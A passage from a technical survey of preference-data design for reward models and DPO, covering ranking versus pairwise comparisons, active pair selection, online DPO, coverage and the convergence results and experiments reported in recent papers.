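Under these assumptions, ranking three or four answers is better than comparing a single pair, even when prompts are free. Ranking nine is not, and in practice it would do worse than the table shows because sorting nine answers can take 19 or more comparisons.

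The advantage disappears if a judge's errors affect the whole ranking. A contractor who misreads the prompt may get most of the pairs wrong, and collecting more answers to the same prompt does not average out the error. Such errors belong in t² instead of s². With t² = 3 and s² = 2, a single pair is as noisy as before, but if prompts are free, a ranking of four has 42% more variance than single pairs for the same budget.

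*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) raises a related doubt about the Plackett-Luce model. Under that model, comparisons of pairs with no answer in common are independent, so one ranking of K answers provides K/2 independent comparisons (rounded down). A learner could put several copies of answers A and B in one list and get several independent comparisons of A with B. The paper acknowledges that this may be an artefact of the model, since a human judge is unlikely to rank each copy independently.

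### More answers per prompt in test data

Later experiments on these choices mostly replaced human judges with a reward model whose scores count as the truth. This makes thousands of controlled trials practical, but it largely leaves out the shared errors that arise when a human judge gets tired or misreads a prompt.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) studied the data used to test reward models, not the data used to train them. They wanted a test on which a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of a chatbot trained with it. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels. They then treated each model in turn as the ground truth and measured how well the test accuracy of the other nine predicted the quality of the chatbots trained with them.

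For best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot generates n answers and the reward model picks one, the correlation was 0.635 with two answers per prompt and 0.656 with five. For chatbots trained with PPO, it was 0.642 with two and 0.671 with five. Five answers require more judgements than two, so these figures alone don't show which is better for a given budget.

The researchers therefore also fixed the number of comparisons, simulating noisy Bradley-Terry judgements and using a sorting algorithm to turn them into rankings. More answers per prompt still helped best-of-n sampling, although the benefit soon faded when the number of comparisons was small. More answers made no significant difference for PPO.

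The best-of-n result contradicts the rule that one comparison per prompt is best, but the rule assumes that each comparison yields only one pair. A sorting algorithm can rank five answers with about seven comparisons, which gives ten pairs. Best-of-n sampling also depends entirely on ranking many answers to the same prompt, which a test with two answers per prompt checks only crudely. The PPO result is closer to what the rule predicts, since extra answers brought no clear gain.

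### Comparing answers to different prompts

One way to cover more prompts in the training data is to compare answers to two different prompts, so that each judgement covers two prompts instead of one. The Bradley-Terry loss allows this because it needs only two scores, and Sun and colleagues argue that these comparisons are also labelled more accurately. If the scores of answers to one prompt have a variance of 1, a Bradley-Terry judge labels 67.5% of random pairs correctly. If the average score also varies between prompts with a variance of 1, the scores in pairs from different prompts tend to be further apart, and the judge labels 72.5% of those pairs correctly.

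In an experiment with 40,000 simulated judgements per reward model, on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, reward models trained on pairs of answers to different prompts did better than those trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt. The models were compared by best-of-500 sampling, which depends only on choosing among answers to one prompt, so the gain did not come only from learning which prompts tend to get good answers.

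Two further tests suggest that pairs from different prompts worked better because answers to the same prompt were often too similar. The researchers generated ten answers per prompt and compared the two in the middle of the ranking. Training on these pairs often produced a reward model that didn't help, and pairs from different prompts were far better. When the researchers compared the best answer with the worst instead, the advantage of using different prompts mostly disappeared. Randomly chosen answers to the same prompt were about as close in score as the two middle ones. Meta addressed the same problem by using different model variants and temperatures to generate answers to the same prompt.

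It is doubtful whether people could supply such labels. A simulated judge scores every answer on one scale, but a person has no obvious way to decide whether a good poem is better than a mediocre explanation of tax law. If people used different rules to decide, the labels could become noisier instead of more accurate.

### Choosing informative pairs

The budget formula treats pairs as random draws. Developers can also generate many answers and ask people only about the pairs that should teach the reward model most. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, measure this with Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data determine a model's parameters. If the reward is a weighted sum of features φ, one comparison of answers a and b contributes

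p(1 − p) · (φ(a) − φ(b))(φ(a) − φ(b))ᵀ,

where p is the probability that a wins. The first factor is 0.25 for an even match but only 0.0099 when one answer wins 99% of the time. The second factor is a matrix that grows with the difference between the answers' features. The best pair therefore consists of two answers that differ a lot but whose comparison could go either way. Two nearly identical answers also make an even match, but judging them teaches the model very little.

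Shen and colleagues add up these matrices for a batch of pairs and look for the batch whose sum has the largest determinant. This method, called D-optimal design, minimises the volume of the region in which the true weights probably lie. For a neural network, they use the outputs of the second-to-last layer as features.

In each round of the experiment, the researchers drew 500 prompts with ten answers each, giving 22,500 possible pairs of answers to the same prompt. A selection rule chose 125 to 1,000 pairs from a sample of up to 20,000, a simulated judge labelled them, and the researchers retrained the reward model. They compared eight rules on three language models and two datasets. The two D-optimal rules, one of which also took earlier judgements into account, gave the best and most stable results, beating rules that selected only for uncertain outcomes or only for large differences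 in predicted reward. Smaller batches worked better because new judgements could inform the choice of the next pairs sooner.

In an illustration with two features, the D-optimal rule often compared several points with the same one, so reusing an answer in several pairs, as a ranking does, is not always wasteful. Allowing pairs from different prompts helped every rule, with the largest gain for the rule that picked pairs with the most uncertain outcomes.

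Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, report a much larger benefit from choosing pairs, but for an easier problem. They simulated 100 fixed items, with no language model, and chose the pairs whose outcomes were most uncertain given the results so far. Their method used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while a Bradley-Terry model fitted to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to do better. Each item appeared in dozens of comparisons, so the algorithm could use earlier results to find closely matched items. When people judge an answer only once, there are no earlier results for it, and the reward model has to predict which comparisons will be close. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, used a language model's own predictions to choose pairs and found that labelling the pair with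 the smallest predicted difference worked better than labelling a random one.

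## Direct preference optimization on pairs drawn from the current model

RLHF fits a reward model and then trains the language model on the reward model's scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) merged these two stages by using the language model's own probabilities as scores.

### From the reward objective to a loss on pairs

RLHF usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the chatbot as it was before this training. If π(y) is the model's probability of giving answer y to a prompt, the objective is

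average of r(y) over answers from π − β · KL(π, π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers y sampled from π. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers and grows as those probabilities differ more. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

Rearranging the objective gives β log Z − β · KL(π, π*), where

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

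and Z is the number that makes these probabilities add up to 1. Only the KL term depends on π, so the best model is π*. Suppose the reference model gives a good answer 20% of the time and a bad one 80%, and the good answer scores 1 point higher. With β = 0.5 the best model gives the good answer 65% of the time, and with β = 0.1 it does so 99.98% of the time.

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it is a sum over all possible answers. Rafailov and colleagues therefore solved the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so log Z cancels. Putting the model in training in place of π* gives each answer an implied score s(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). For a winner w and a loser l, the reward-model loss with these scores and its gradient are

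L = log(1 + exp(−(s(w) − s(l)))),

∇L = −β · (1 − p) · (∇log π(w) − ∇log π(l)),

where p is again the Bradley-Terry probability that w wins.

The factor 1 − p is the weight of the pair. At the start, the model equals the reference, so every implied score is 0 and the weight is 0.5. The weight is 0.12 if the winner leads by 2 points and 0.88 if the loser leads by 2. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight. With β = 0.1, a lead of 2 means the odds of the winner against the loser are 485 million times as high as under the reference model. Over a 200-word answer, this is a factor of only about 1.1 per word.

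### Stored pairs and fresh pairs

The original form of DPO trains on a fixed dataset. Before training, the reference model generates two answers to each prompt, and people choose between them. Developers often reuse public datasets instead, in which the answers come from other models. The loss can still be computed, because it requires only a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt.

Online DPO uses on-policy pairs, which come from the model as it currently stands. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a version by Guo and colleagues that repeats three steps:

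1. Draw two answers to a prompt from the current model.
2. Ask a judge which one is better.
3. Update the model with the DPO loss on that pair.

The judge is another language model, because human judgements would be too expensive. Many implementations work in rounds, collecting a large batch of pairs from the current model, training on the batch, and then drawing new pairs from the updated model.

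The reference model can also change between rounds. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that replaces it with the latest model each round. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) warns against this because the rewards compound. After K perfect rounds, the model is proportional to π_ref · exp(K·r/β), which puts almost all its probability on the best answer as K grows. In the example above with β = 0.5, the good answer's probability would rise from 65% after one round to 99% after three, although the original objective's optimum is 65%.

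### The effect of training on the sampler

When the model draws the pairs, its parameters affect the average loss in two ways. They determine the loss on each pair and also how often each pair comes up. The full gradient is the average over pairs of

∇L + L · (∇log π(w) + ∇log π(l)).

Online DPO uses only ∇L, as if the pairs came from a fixed dataset. The 2016 translation method uses only the sampler term, because its loss on a given pair does not depend on the model. Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) use both terms in *SAIL* and argue that most online methods align models less well because they ignore the sampler term. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the full gradient to rankings of several answers.

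However, with the sampler term, the objective does not generally lead to π*. The term makes pairs with a high loss less likely, and a high loss means that the judgement was hard to predict, not that the answers were bad. Suppose there are only two possible answers, the reference model gives each 50%, β is 1 and the good answer scores 2 points higher. π* gives the good answer 88% of the time, and ordinary online DPO has its optimum there, but the full objective is lowest at about 75%. The judgement is easy to predict for a pair with one good and one bad answer, whereas with two copies of the good answer, each copy is equally likely to be preferred. The model can therefore lower its loss by continuing to produce bad answers. Ding and colleagues still report better results than earlier iterative methods.

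It is also harder to optimise. In *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied it for log-linear models whose feature vectors have norm at most 1. They proved that it has a single well-behaved peak if the parameters stay within 0.174/β of their starting point. Within that region, the implied probability that one answer beats another stays between 41% and 59%, so the guarantee covers only models that have learned very little. Outside it, about 1/ε² samples are enough to reach a point where the objective is nearly flat, but that point may not be the best. Adding a second KL penalty gives convergence to the best point over a larger region with roughly 1/ε samples, but it also changes which point is best.

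Each update in ordinary online DPO changes the pairs that define the next loss, so Ghadimi and Lan's theorem, which assumes a fixed objective, does not apply. But if the Bradley-Terry model holds and the language model can represent π*, then π* minimises the DPO loss for every sampler, and only the weights on different pairs change. If preferences are circular, the minimiser changes with the sampler, as it does for chatbot leaderboards.

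### Coverage

Coverage measures how well the sampled answers represent those that π* would give. Kim, Yun and colleagues describe each answer by a list of features and define coverage as the smallest number C such that, in every direction of the feature space, the variance of answers from π* is at most C times the variance of answers from the sampler. A lower C means better coverage.

Suppose the only feature is whether an answer explains its reasoning. If π* explains its reasoning half the time and the current model does so 1% of the time, the feature's variance is 0.25 under π* and 0.0099 under the current model, and C is about 25. Only 2% of pairs from the current model contain exactly one answer that explains its reasoning, compared with 50% of pairs from π*, so it takes about 25 times as many judgements to collect the same number of informative comparisons from the current model.

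If the sampler never draws the good answers, the DPO loss is the same whatever probability the model gives them. Kim, Bai and colleagues show that, in a single gradient step, an answer's probability rises if it beats its sampled opponents more often than the model predicts, falls if it beats them less often, and stays the same if it never appears.

That result treats each answer separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all its answers. In their experiment, a step on one pair also raised the probability of an answer similar to the winner. This can help a rare good answer if a similar one is sampled and wins, but it can also do harm. When they trained on many pairs at once, the probabilities of many winning answers fell, which they attribute partly to similarities between answers.

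### Fixed data against repeated rounds

Fresh pairs help because coverage can improve during training. Even a rough first batch moves the model towards π*, so that its next answers are more informative. Kim, Yun and colleagues turned this into a convergence result for online DPO with one judgement per sampled pair. They assume that

- judgements follow the Bradley-Terry model;
- the language model is log-linear in known features and can represent π*;
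- answers from π* vary in every feature direction;
- coverage improves in a regular way as the model approaches π*;
- each round finds the exact minimum of the DPO loss on its batch.

Let ε be the allowed distance between the learned parameters and those of π*, R the largest distance from π* at which training may start, and C the worst coverage within distance R. In the worst case, any method that uses only pairs from the starting model needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons. Online DPO needs about log(R/ε) rounds, each with a batch on the order of C or R²/ε², whichever is larger.

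With C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, and with constants omitted, fixed data requires a million comparisons, while online DPO requires 40,000, in four rounds of 10,000. For ε = 0.01, fixed data requires 100 million and online DPO requires 1.75 million, in seven rounds of 250,000. The online method still has a 1/ε² factor, but that factor no longer multiplies the poor initial coverage.

These figures show only how the two methods scale. The online bound also contains a factor of about 2,800, even when the implied scores are small, and further factors that grow with the number of features. Sampling on-policy doesn't remove the initial search for good answers, because the first batch must be large enough to make up for the starting model's limited coverage.

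The analysis suggests that batches should be large at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when small errors matter. Kim, Yun and colleagues also propose drawing half of the data from a fixed distribution designed to cover all feature directions. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of comparisons does not depend on C. But computing that distribution over every possible prompt and answer is impossible for ordinary text without further approximation.

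The experiments fit the prediction. In one, a Pythia model with about a billion parameters learned to summarise posts, a larger reward model chose between two summaries per post, and GPT-5 mini judged the results. The Pythia model kept improving over five rounds of online DPO, whereas five passes over the first round's pairs produced early gains that soon levelled off and partly reversed.

They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to answer general questions, with a reward model as the judge. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, with a correction for length. The starting model won 32.0% of comparisons. Three passes over fixed data raised this to 41.3%, while three online rounds raised it to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4%. In both experiments, the online method received new labels in every round while the other method reused its labels, so some of the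 advantage may come from having more labels rather than better pairs.

### How the sampler changes the rate

The sampler affects both which answers are covered and how quickly the model learns their scores. Shi and colleagues explain why their combination of uniform and reversed draws makes the error shrink quadratically. When the implied score difference for a pair is slightly wrong, the gradient is proportional to the error times the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve, which is steep for evenly matched answers and almost flat when one answer is far better. Uniform sampling therefore corrects lopsided pairs too slowly.

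For a score difference of x, one divided by the slope is

2 + exp(x) + exp(−x).

Uniform draws contribute the constant 2, and the reversed draws, made in proportion to exp(r) and exp(−r), contribute the two exponentials. The combined sampler therefore cancels the change in slope, so a well-chosen step size can remove nearly all of the error in one step.

After T steps, the error is guaranteed to be at most 0.588^T for uniform sampling and 0.611^(2^T − 1) for the version that uses the model's own implied scores. After five steps, these bounds are 0.07 and 0.0000002. Besides exact gradients, the proof assumes true scores between 0 and 1 and a separate parameter for every answer. The last assumption doesn't hold for a language model, which has far too many possible answers.

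Shi and colleagues adapted the sampler to language models by mixing the current model with the reference model. They trained for three rounds and measured how often a reward model scored the trained model's answers to test prompts higher than the reference model's.

| Pairs drawn from | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| Current model | 78.3% | 83.5% |
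| One answer from each | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7% | 84.4% |

Sampling pairs from the current model instead of the reference model added about 5 points. The mixed sampler added 2.4 points on one dataset and 0.9 on the other, where the standard deviation across three runs was as high as 1.7. The reward model that scored the results also labelled the training pairs, so the results measure how highly that model rates each method's outputs, not whether people would agree.

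### Regret for the best answer

Learning which answer is best may take fewer comparisons than learning the right probability for every answer. Kang (2026) analysed a greedy algorithm for this easier task in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*. After each judgement, the algorithm refits its scores to all past comparisons and draws the next pair from the resulting model. It is greedy in that it adds no bonus for exploring uncertain answers.

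Kang measures the reward lost by choosing the answer with the highest learned score instead of the truly best one. The total expected loss stays below a fixed bound, no matter how many rounds are run. An earlier analysis of the same greedy method bounded total regret by a multiple of log T after T rounds, but it counted every error in the model's probabilities. Kang's result also holds for online DPO if each update fits all past pairs exactly. The usual version instead takes a step on new pairs and then discards them.

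The crucial assumption is that, for every prompt and every set of scores the algorithm might learn, the best answer leads all others by some minimum gap. Once the estimation error is small enough, the algorithm then picks the best answer and loses nothing further. Ordinary text often violates this assumption, because two excellent answers may differ only by a comma.

The bound can also be enormous because it contains a factor of exp(8B/β), where B is the largest possible score. With B = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor exceeds 10³⁴. The result also does not favour fresh pairs, since expected regret falls exponentially with the number of comparisons when using a fixed dataset from the reference model, and the bound for that case has no exp(8B/β) factor. This is consistent with the requirement of C/ε² comparisons, which applies to recovering all the parameters to within ε and not to picking a clear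 winner.

In a simulation with six possible answers, total regret, averaged over 50 runs, levelled off as predicted, after about 100 of 200 rounds. But Kang had searched for a problem with a clear gap and used the 47th candidate, in which the best answer always led by at least 0.27 points.

### Random and active pair selection

An online system can generate several answers to a prompt but submit only one pair to the judge. Generating the extra answers takes computing time but no additional judgements. By contrast, methods that train on the best and worst of several answers first need a score for every answer.

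Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested whether choosing the pairs carefully is worthwhile. Their active method first selected the prompts on which the model's answers were least predictable, then chose from those the pairs with the largest difference in implied score. They compared it with picking pairs at random, using the same number of judgements. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with judges ranging from a small DeBERTa model to GPT-5.

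Active selection brought no consistent gain. With Qwen3-1.7B and Skywork, a strong reward model, as the judge, both methods won roughly 50 to 60% of comparisons against the starting model, with no significant difference between them. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, active selection did worse. It also made each cycle of selection and training take about 20 times as long.

Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs from a capable model are already informative enough. The DPO weight offers another possible reason. The active method favours pairs where the model strongly prefers one response. If that response leads by 2 points and the judge agrees, the weight is only 0.12, so the step is large only when the judge disagrees. Selecting pairs with uncertain outcomes, which helped in some reward-model experiments, might therefore behave differently, but Oh and colleagues tested only one active method.

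Active selection sometimes prevented a collapse. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness with DeBERTa as the judge, random selection lowered accuracy on seven standard benchmarks by an average of 12.4 points, compared with 0.4 for active selection. With the safety model Beaver as the judge, the drop was 9.6 points for random selection and zero for active selection. The random selection results had standard deviations of 14 to 16 points because some runs collapsed and others did not. The difference between random and active selection was much smaller for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B.

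The choice of judge mattered more than the choice of pairs. Some models trained with DeBERTa as the judge won over 90% of the comparisons it judged, yet lost more than 10 points on the benchmarks. Drawing pairs from the current model cannot correct for a poor judge, because online DPO converges to the judge's preferences.

### When the model's own pairs help or hurt

A weak model's own answers may be too poor or too similar to teach it much. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared on-policy pairs with pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers from other models. One preference model, PairRM, labelled all the pairs. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

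| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| One round, fixed pairs | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| One round, on-policy pairs | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Two rounds, fixed pairs | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Fixed pairs, then on-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

On-policy pairs were clearly better for Llama-3, which had already gone through extensive training on instructions. Two rounds of them raised its win rate to 44.5%. For Zephyr, fixed pairs brought more than twice the gain of on-policy pairs in the first round. After that round, on-policy pairs worked about four times as well as additional fixed pairs. Phi-2 did slightly worse with on-policy pairs, but all its scores were so low that the differences may be noise.

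Sun, Li and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing training into two stages. A model first needs diverse answers to learn what the judge prefers, then high-quality answers to refine what it has learned. A similar explanation is coverage. Zephyr's own answers were initially short and weak, so a dataset from other models probably contained more of the answers it needed to learn. After a round of training on that dataset, Zephyr could produce better answers, and comparisons between them became more useful.

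Order also mattered for Zephyr. After a first round on its own pairs, it still did better with fixed pairs in the second round, gaining 8.5 points. When to switch to on-policy pairs therefore depends on what the model can already produce, not on how many rounds it has completed. Sun, Li and colleagues propose a test that estimates whether the fixed answers or the model's own are closer to the distribution the judge prefers. A developer can run it before paying for another round of comparisons.
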